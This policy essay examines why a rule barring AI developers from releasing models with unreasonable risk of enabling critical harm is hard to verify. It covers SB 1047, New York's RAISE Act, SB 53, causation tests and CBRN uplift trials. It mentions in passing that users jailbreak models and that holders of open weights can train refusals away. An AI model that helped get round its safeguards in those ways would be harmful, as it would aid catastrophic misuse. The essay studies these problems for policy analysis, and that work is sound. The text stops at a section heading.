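# Why a rule against enabling critical harm is hard to verify for general-purpose AI models

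## What the rule says and where it has been tried

A rule against enabling critical harm forbids an AI developer (the company or body that trains a model and decides how to release it) from releasing a model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause a disaster or materially help someone else cause one. The rule covers very large disasters, such as a chemical weapon that kills a crowd or a cyberattack that does half a billion dollars of damage to a power grid. California's legislature passed a rule of this kind in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. New York's governor signed another in December 2025 and signed its repeal in March 2026. Both states ended up with laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A rule against enabling critical harm demands more than these laws do, and it is difficult in practice to find out whether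 a developer has kept it.

### General-purpose models and their safeguards

These laws cover general-purpose models. A developer trains such a model on broad data, and the model can then do many kinds of task, most of which the developer never foresaw. A single model can draft contracts, correct computer code and explain organic chemistry. California's 2025 statute uses the term "foundation model" and defines it by breadth of training data, generality of output and adaptability to a wide range of tasks (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation).

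A developer can release a model in two ways. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users send requests and receive answers without getting a copy. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted in training that help determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, train it further or combine it with other software, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The state laws treat both as release. SB 53, for instance, counts a model as deployed once the developer lets outsiders use, alter or copy it, or build it into other programs.

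A hazardous capability is something a model can do that would help a person cause a critical harm, though it may also serve lawful work. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from using such a capability. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers), and close the accounts of users who keep making dangerous requests. Users sometimes get past these safeguards by prompting the model in a particular way, called a jailbreak. The developer can fix the weakness if it hosts the model, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the classifier.

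### Three ways to write a rule

Suppose a man wants to release a nerve agent in a railway station. He has some training in chemistry but is stuck on one step of the synthesis, so he asks a general-purpose model for help.

A rule on the user's conduct forbids him to make or use the weapon. The police and the courts examine what one person bought, wrote, made and intended. His exchange with the model may be used as evidence, as a library record might, but the developer is not on trial.

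A rule on the developer's procedures applies before a user has typed anything. It might require the developer to write a plan for testing whether the model can help with chemical weapons, carry out the plan, publish a summary of the results and report serious incidents. An inspector compares the plan with what the staff did. A developer that skips a promised test breaks the rule even if no user ever mentions nerve agents, while one that follows all the required procedures complies even if a user gets a nerve agent with the model's help.

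A model-level use restriction makes the developer answerable for what anyone can use the model to do. Under such a rule, it matters whether the model would have given the man his missing step, whether he could have found it some other way, and how likely it was that someone like him would be among the users. The developer's paperwork is evidence on these points but does not settle them, because a developer may faithfully follow an excellent plan and still release a model that carries an unreasonable risk.

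Real bills mix these forms. The two bills that contained a model-level use restriction listed it among many procedural duties, which is one reason public debate about them so often failed to distinguish the restriction from the duties.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 changed considerably in the legislature, mostly in how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analysed the March 2024 version. Under that version, a developer decided before training began whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety. The developer certified the determination under penalty of perjury.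 It had to count capabilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model, so its certification covered versions that did not yet exist. A developer that made an error in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error promptly and stopped operating the model until it met the requirements. A developer that could not make the determination had to build safeguards, and could not release the model while there remained an unreasonable risk that an individual could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

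In June 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that removed a "limited duty exemption", which had grown out of the positive safety determination, and added third-party audits. Opponents said that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could end in catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible" in a letter. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agreed that such certainty was impossible, because it is so hard to elicit everything a large model can do, but said that the bill did not require it. The text at the time of the letter required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The last amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", the familiar standard of negligence law, and Brookings thought that the misreading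 had probably contributed to the change.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day. Section 22603(c) bars a developer from using a covered model, or making it available to customers or the public, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative of it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban does not apply to training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with other laws. The bill initially defines covered models as those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train, plus some costly modifications of them. Derivatives include plain copies, altered copies and copies combined with other software. The bill's cybersecurity duty covers only derivatives that the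 developer controls, but section 22603(c) has no such limit.

To materially enable a harm is to contribute to it enough to count in law without being its only cause. Critical harm takes four forms in the bill:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or for which it gives precise instructions;
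- the same toll from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill does not specify how many casualties count as "mass casualties". It also excludes some harms, including those that come from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

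The duty to build safeguards is a duty of reasonable care, and the bill lists what a court may consider in judging it: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compares with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risk. Section 22603(c) does not mention care. Read literally, it depends on whether the unreasonable risk exists, so a careful developer that misjudged the risk would be in breach. A court might well have softened this by interpreting "unreasonable" in light of what careful developers do, but no court ever had the chance to interpret the section.

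Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with checking compliance. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people deploy a system, and so applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted consequences for "bad actors" to be "clear and enforceable". He did not discuss whether anyone could have enforced section 22603(c).

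### New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53

The next attempt came from Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes in New York, whose Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025. Its central prohibition is shorter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer may not deploy a frontier model (roughly, one of the largest and most expensive to train) "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Act defines critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage, which fills the gap California had left. The harm must come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious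 crime if a person did it. The Act has no open-ended category of comparable harms.

The drafters made it harder to hold a developer responsible when a person uses the model to cause harm, as the man with the nerve agent does. Under an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill, the developer was responsible if its activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to do the damage. The version that passed requires that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and that a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Neither version defines how much risk is unreasonable, and the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* noted that this wording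 leaves questions for later regulation or litigation.

By then California had passed SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but it does not ban the release of a risky model. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and make no materially false statements about any of this. SB 53 still defines a disaster, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but it uses the definition to set what a developer must assess and write about, whereas SB 1047 used it to set what a developer must not risk by releasing a model.

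In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) listed the ban on releasing models of unreasonable risk among the parts that would be removed. Under the new language, Lapowsky wrote in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an...*, developers would have to publish the results of their safety tests but could still release a model that had failed them. In negotiations, the sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and secured more detailed safety plans and a new state office, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They did not get the ban restored. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis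 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is closer to a concern about verification than anything in Newsom's veto, though it is about the clarity of the duties rather than the evidence that developers have met them.

Hochul signed the original text on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, and both Alston & Bird (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* give that date as 19 March. If that date is right, the ban was in force in New York for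 the eight days before she signed the rewrite.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier article with duties that are close to California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. Lapowsky's point about failed tests needs a qualification, because the amended Act penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A large developer is therefore bound by any promise in its framework to hold back a model that fails certain tests. But the developer sets that condition itself and may revise it, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The one outright bar on deployment that remains is that a large frontier developer may not deploy a model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, giving its owners, addresses and points of contact. An official can check that by looking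 in a register.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two surviving laws and finds that they define catastrophic risk the same way and require the same frameworks. Besides the reporting deadlines, the main differences are that California protects whistleblowers at the companies and New York requires the disclosure statement.

| Text | Bars release on grounds of risk? | Maximum civil penalty | Status | Source |
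|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that do harm or pose an imminent threat | Vetoed September 2024 | California Legislature |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced March 2026 | New York State Senate |
| SB 53 | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Morrison Foerster |
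| RAISE Act as amended | No | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 | New York State Senate |

### What it would mean to verify the rule

Verification means gathering evidence that lets someone other than the developer judge, with a stated level of confidence, whether the developer followed a rule. Designers of a verification system must decide who checks, what they examine, and how confident they must be before they reach a conclusion.

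SB 1047 went furthest in answering these questions. From 2026 it would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year, and the Attorney General could have demanded the auditor's full report. A senior officer of the company would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, but a developer's own statement counts as verification only when an outsider tests it. The auditor would have had a right to any unredacted material the audit required, and the developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them.

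The bill set a standard for checking compliance with a developer's safety protocol, but not with the ban in section 22603(c). A developer had to state the protocol's requirements objectively, and specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. The auditor had to assess compliance with the whole section, including the ban, but the bill did not specify how small the remaining risk had to be or how sure of that the auditor had to be. By 2027, a state agency was to issue auditing rules and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which might have supplied a standard. The drafters plainly saw that following the protocol might not prevent critical harm, since they required the annual statement to assess the risk that compliance "may be insufficient" to do so.

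SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to consider "external verifiability" when it recommends changes to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. Those definitions depend on questions with definite answers that are probably already on record, such as whether a training run took more than 10^26 operations or whether a company earned more than $500 million last year. It is much harder to verify whether a model carries an unreasonable risk of helping someone make a nerve agent, because that question has no such definite answer.

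### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that nobody can verify a model-level use restriction against critical harm rests on four premises.

1. A breach depends on events after release and on whether the model made a difference to them. The wording looks forward, to what a model "will cause or materially enable". It therefore takes in who will use the model, what they will attempt and whether they would have managed without it. The man with the nerve agent may never appear, or he may already have found his missing step in a textbook.

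2. The dangerous capability also serves lawful users, so the developer has to tell users apart. The chemistry that gets the man past his failed synthesis may also help someone who makes pesticides or treats poisoning, and the two may type much the same question.

3. Tests before release can find a breach but cannot rule one out. A tester who gets the missing step out of the model has shown that the model can supply it. A tester who tries and fails has shown that those particular attempts failed.

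4. Evidence after release is late, partial and in the developer's hands. The developer holds the records of what users asked and which accounts it closed. Copies that people run from open weights may leave no records with the developer at all, and the plainest evidence of all, a mass poisoning, arrives when the rule has already failed in its purpose.

The conclusion is that no developer can show, and no inspector can establish with a stated level of confidence, that the developer has kept the rule. Without premise 2, a developer could remove the capability without harming anyone who had a lawful use for it, and the inspector would only have to confirm that it was gone. Premises 3 and 4 are both needed because adequate evidence from either before or after release would give the inspector a basis for judging compliance. Under premise 1, that evidence would have to cover the conduct of people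 whom neither the developer nor the inspector has met, and what those people could have done without the model.

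## When a model counts as having enabled a harm

According to the first premise, whether a developer has broken the rule depends on whether its model made a difference to what somebody did. SB 1047 uses the phrase "materially enable" without defining it, and lawyers and philosophers have several tests for when one thing contributes to another. These tests agree in simple cases but give different results when the help was small, when the person could have got it from several sources, or when it is known only to have made success somewhat more likely. Help from a general-purpose model often has all three features.

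### Four tests

Suppose the man with the nerve agent gets his missing step from a model, and the attack kills two hundred people. In ordinary speech, the man, not the model, caused the deaths. The word "enable" extends the rule to cover helping someone else cause harm.

The usual legal test for such help is whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call a factor that passes this test a but-for cause, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in *Causation* (1973). The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often apply the test by considering whether the attacker could have done the harm anyway. The test doesn't measure how important a factor was. If only one shop would sell the man his glassware, the sale was as much a but-for cause of the deaths as the model's answer was.

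A test of material contribution measures how important a factor was in causing the harm. California's standard jury instruction defines a "substantial factor" as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. In most cases the instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the conduct usually has to pass the but-for test too.

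A factor can also make a type of harm more likely even when nobody can tell which cases it caused. Smoking raises the rate of lung cancer, but some smokers who get the disease would have got it anyway. Most evidence about AI models concerns overall risk rather than individual cases, because researchers can compare groups of people with and without a model but cannot test whether a particular attacker would have succeeded without one.

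In California, SB 1047 refers to the risk that a model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm, and SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that it will "materially contribute" to deaths or damage. Under either text, a developer has to estimate both how likely a disaster is and whether its model would have contributed enough to count.

### Why the risk has to double

Suppose a certain kind of plot succeeds 2% of the time when the plotters have everything except the model, and 3% of the time when they also have the model. Out of 1,000 such plots, 20 would succeed without the model and 30 would succeed with it. If the model never spoils a plot that would have worked, 20 of those 30 would have succeeded anyway and 10 needed the model. So if we know only that a plot with the model succeeded, the chance that it needed the model is 10 in 30, or one third.

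If the chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the chance that the model made the difference to a given success is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. This exceeds one half only when p₁ is more than twice p₀. In a civil case the plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so if p₀ is 2%, as in this example, the model would have to raise the success rate above 4%. A US federal appeals court applying California law reasoned this way in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), when it required the plaintiffs to show that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the likelihood of birth defects.

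Under the doubling test, a court with only these figures would not attribute any of the thirty disasters to the model in the example, even though the model raises the number of disasters by half. The ban in SB 1047 might avoid this problem because it concerns future harm, and ten extra disasters per thousand plots are a risk whichever ten they turn out to be. But that depends on reading "materially enable" as raising the probability of harm. If each future harm has to be one that the model would more likely than not have made possible, the ban has the same problem.

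### Help that was available elsewhere

SB 1047 and SB 53 both excuse a developer whose model merely repeats public information, but they define public information differently. SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), excludes harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources, not counting covered models and their derivatives. SB 53, also reproduced by AGORA, excludes risks posed by information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" from some source that isn't a foundation model.

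SB 1047's wording depends on what an ordinary person could reasonably find, and a procedure in an obscure journal may be public but beyond that person's reach. SB 53 does not mention the searcher and depends on whether the information is available elsewhere in a similar form. The form matters because a model can gather twenty scattered facts, put them in order and explain them to a beginner. The finished plan may not exist anywhere else in a similar form, even if each fact is easy to find.

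SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ over which AI models count as other sources. SB 1047 excludes only covered models (roughly the largest and most expensive ones) and their derivatives, while SB 53 excludes all foundation models, whatever their size.

| Where else the man could have found the step | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A popular textbook that explains it in much the same way | Excused | Excused |
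| A specialist paper that gives it in much the same way but that an ordinary person would struggle to find | Probably not excused | Excused if the paper is public |
| A small, easily available general-purpose model that is neither a covered model nor derived from one | Excused | Not excused |
| A rival's covered model | Not excused | Not excused |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. But the exemption protects developers less than SB 1047 would have when the information is available from other AI models. Neither bill addresses what happens when someone posts a model's answer on a public forum, so that the information came from a foundation model but is available from a source that isn't one.

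A rival's model can still matter under the causation test. SB 1047 separately excludes harms that the developer's own creation or release of a model did not cause or materially enable. Suppose two developers have each released a covered model that would give the man his step, and he happens to ask the first. Under a but-for test, the first developer can reply that he would otherwise have asked the second model, and the second developer can reply that he never used its model. If both replies succeed, neither developer counts as having enabled the attack.

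The Minnesota Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in 1920, when a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire might have been enough, so the railway could have argued that its own made no difference. The court upheld a verdict against the railway because its fire was a substantial element in the damage. The legal scholar Richard Wright later developed a general test for such cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, a factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the harm.

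Both fires burned, but the man used only one of the two models. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces the harm and a backup goes unused. Under Wright's test, the first model still contributed to the attack, because its advice was sufficient together with the man's training and materials, which would not have been sufficient without it. The second model did not contribute. The but-for test gives the opposite result for the first model, so the outcome depends on which test a court chooses, and SB 1047 does not specify one.

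The comparison favours a new model even more when it is made before release. If an equally helpful model is already available and will stay available, releasing another may add very little risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to Beam, which the company released with open weights in November 2026. Reflection judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. This was the highest score of thirteen open models, but all thirteen beat the 31% reference score for human experts.

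Reflection AI also ran a trial with twenty people who had no science degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The Beam group scored 0.4 on average and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't establish this because nobody in it worked without a model. It weakly suggests that Beam was no more helpful than a model people could already download.

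Reflection could not rely on Kimi K3 as an alternative source under SB 53's exclusion. Under SB 1047's, it would matter whether Kimi K3 was a covered model. But the broader argument from marginal risk needs neither exclusion, and it becomes easier to make with every open release. If five successive releases each raise a plot's chance of success by a fifth, the chance climbs from 2% to about 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its release accounts for only one in six of the successes at that stage, but the five releases together account for about three in five by the end. A rule that compares each model with the latest baseline could therefore allow all five.

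### What the trials have measured

Applying any of these tests requires an estimate of uplift, which is how much more likely or easier the model makes a harm, compared with the other means available. The most direct way to estimate it is a controlled trial, in which some people use a model and comparable people don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic, which makes Claude. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards.

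Early laboratory studies were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees. The research group Active Site ran a larger study in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and to leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet.

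Only four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The models' users succeeded more often at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), although chance could plausibly explain the gap. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62.

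By the earlier formula, a ratio of 1.42 means that the model would have made the difference in about 30% of successes. At the top of the range, it would have done so in 62%, and at the bottom, the models made success less likely. The trial is therefore compatible both with models that a court would find made no difference and with models that would pass the doubling test. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

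The same generation of models looked much more helpful on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But solving these problems accurately is far from building a working weapon. The study was also less tightly controlled, since ten participants alternated between working with and without models, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

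The gap between the two studies probably reflects the difference between knowing what to do and being able to do it by hand. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from such different designs. It recommends measuring separately how much a model helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, carry out physical work and recover from failure.

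Some studies set their own threshold for "material" uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a model from the start, some used only public tools, and some wrote a plan with public tools and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then added safeguards for that domain, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

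Ten per cent of the scale is a reasonable threshold for a laboratory, but a court would use a different one. Several of the scores were estimates, from 0 to 100%, of how likely a plan was to succeed. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 11% would fall short of the threshold even though the model would account for more than four in five of the successes, while a rise from 60% to 70% would meet it even though the model would account for only one in seven. Gupta and colleagues also found that in at least one domain the model had significant effects on both new and revised plans, but in opposite directions. Nobody carried out the plans, so every probability in the study is an expert's guess.

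A model that improves someone's plan may not make their plot more likely to succeed. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used the model without its safeguards and six used only the internet. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Those with the model did significantly better than those without it, but still averaged 4.3 fatal errors, and none wrote a complete protocol. Someone who followed such a protocol exactly would fail, but someone with the skill to find the errors might succeed sooner by using it as a draft.

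For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant uplift in chemistry compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In biology, five teams of three wrote plans for a catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. In an exercise on protecting crops from disease, pairs of a biologist and an AI specialist spent 16 hours on work that expert graders thought would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days. A but-for test is poorly suited to this sort of help, since the experts might have reached the same result without the model three months later.

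Most of the larger trials study novices, who may be the wrong group. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help to experts matters more for the gravest risks and will come first. The relative measure used in the doubling test also understates the danger from skilled groups. If a model raises a capable group's chance of success from 40% to 50%, it accounts for only one in five of the group's successes, but it adds ten successes per hundred plots, compared with one for the novices in the earlier example.

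Even a precise figure for a laboratory task would leave the risk of a disaster uncertain. The trials did not measure whether anyone wants to attempt an attack, can buy the materials and can avoid the police. Active Site provided the laboratory and supplies, and its participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If models were responsible for that doubling, they would account for exactly half of the outbreaks, so it would still not be more likely than not that a model had enabled any given one.

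There is less evidence on cyberattacks. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025), a controlled study with 58 people, found that AI assistance improved their performance, but the tasks were defensive ones, spotting phishing emails and detecting intrusions. For offensive tasks, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice who used an AI hacking framework with 29 people who had entered a security contest the year before. A comparison with only one person using AI can show that something is possible, but it can't provide a success rate for the formula.

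### Small steps, other software and bad advice

Suppose the man asks only how to keep moisture out of a reaction, a common question among chemistry students that doesn't mention a weapon. If moisture was his only remaining obstacle, the answer was a but-for cause of the attack, but it is much less clear that it was a material contribution. A court might treat it as routine advice, like the sale of the glassware, or as the most important help he received, because he had everything else. He could also divide his questions between five models, so that each answer was necessary and none looked important. The foreseeability condition in New York's RAISE Act would have narrowed the range of such cases, but a developer can foresee that somebody will misuse chemistry advice without being able to foresee which answer will matter.

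A model can also be part of a larger system. A hacker might connect a general-purpose model to a program that scans networks and runs attacks, and let the model choose what to try next. AGORA's text of SB 1047 excuses the developer if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm, while SB 53 refers to whether the model materially contributed to the harm itself. These tests can give different results, because a model might greatly improve the program's general ability to find weaknesses even though the damaging attack used a weakness the program would have found without it. To check, an investigator would have to run the program without the model, and then perhaps with a cheaper one. If the cheaper model worked equally well, there would again be a dispute over whether a rival's model could have done the same.

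A model can also spoil plots that would have worked, by giving bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and one of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic said that some of its technical suggestions "would actually guarantee failure". In the earlier example, 20 of a thousand plots succeed without the model and 30 succeed with it. If the model ruins 10 of the original 20 and makes 20 others succeed, the total is still 30, but the model made the difference in 20 of them, so the chance that it was responsible for a given success is two thirds instead of one third. A trial that reports only each group's success rate cannot distinguish these two cases. One third is the lowest figure consistent with those rates, and a court would need some reason to believe that the model never spoiled a plot before treating it as the true one.

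If the bad advice only causes the man to fail, nobody has suffered a critical harm. The developer could still have broken the ban, because the ban concerns the risk at the time of release, and the next person might have received better advice.

### What makes a risk unreasonable

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls "unreasonable risk" an extremely common legal standard but explains it circularly, as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". Courts have been more specific. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Under this test, a person acts unreasonably by omitting a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected loss it would prevent.

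Suppose a developer could remove the extra risk from its model at a cost of $20 million a year, including the value of the lawful uses it would lose. The model raises a plot's chance of success from 2% to 3%, and a successful plot does $1 billion of damage, leaving deaths aside. If ten groups a year attempt such plots with the model, it adds an expected 0.1 disasters and $100 million in losses a year, so the risk is unreasonable. If one group tries every ten years, the expected loss is $1 million a year and the risk is reasonable, although the model and its uplift are the same. Even the best uplift trial supplies only one of the numbers needed to judge the risk, and neither the developer nor an inspector can observe before release how many groups will try.

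Deaths make the comparison harder, because someone must weigh a small chance of killing hundreds of people against the benefits of a widely used model. Under SB 1047, the developer would have made this judgment first, when it chose whether to release the model. An auditor would have reviewed it, and if the Attorney General disagreed and sued, a court would have made the final decision. The bill made its factors for judging reasonable care "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not have been certain it had taken reasonable care just by matching its competitors.

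Supporters of such rules can reply that juries routinely decide whether a surgeon, a driver or a drug company acted reasonably, without having to calculate the risk precisely. Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, according to the summary of SB 1047. In many cases, courts also have better evidence than population averages. If the man's messages show that he failed at one step for six months, asked the model about it on Monday and had a working procedure on Tuesday, a court has little need to know whether the model doubled the risk for people in general.

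This is a good reason to think that the standard has meaning and that courts could apply it, but it is less help to an inspector who has to decide before release. The inspector has no messages to read and no particular plot to reconstruct, only forecasts about people who may never attempt any harm. SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction at that stage. A court can always decide such a case, because the party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is too weak either way. The Attorney General would normally carry that burden, so the developer could win and release the model without anyone having established that the risk was reasonable.

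## Keeping one person from a capability that others may use

According to the second premise, the capability that would help the man with the nerve agent also serves lawful chemists, so the developer has to tell him apart from them. That requires knowing what he is asking for, who he is, and why he wants the answer. The developer can read his request and, at some expense, find out his name and where he works. It has no direct way to learn his purpose, which usually determines whether the answer does harm.

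A developer could avoid the problem by removing the capability from the model. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, reports that this "has so far remained elusive technically" and may damage too many beneficial uses.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Defenders and attackers of software both begin by looking for flaws. Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on a server program that thousands of other organisations also use. One of its engineers gives a general-purpose model the program's source code and asks it to find security flaws. When it finds one, she asks for a short piece of code that demonstrates the flaw, so that she can prove it to the company that sells the program and later check that the repair works. An extortionist who hopes to lock the hospital's records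 could submit the same source code, make the same two requests in the same words and receive the same answers. Their actions differ only after the conversation ends, when the engineer reports the flaw and the extortionist exploits it.

Asking people to explain themselves doesn't help much, because the extortionist can claim to work for the hospital just as the engineer can. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that a safety system that infers a user's purpose from the conversation relies on information an adversary can easily make up. In the paper's example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus.

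In security work, a developer can partly replace asking what a user intends with asking whether the user has permission. Companies hire testers to attack their own systems, and an outsider can check whether the owner signed an authorisation. But a tester who has permission may still misuse the results. Anyone with a lawful copy of a server program can also look for flaws in it on a laptop at home, and any flaw they find will also exist on a hospital server that runs the same program. In chemistry and biology, there is often no owner whose permission could be checked.

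If two people send the same text, a system that sees only the text has to treat them alike. Suppose 10,000 people send a model the same request to find flaws in the server program, and 10 of them are criminals. The model can either answer everyone, which helps the 10 criminals, or refuse everyone, which turns away 9,990 people with good reasons to ask. A better classifier might estimate the proportion of criminals more accurately, which would help the developer choose between answering and refusing, but it couldn't pick out the criminals without information from outside the text.

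### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

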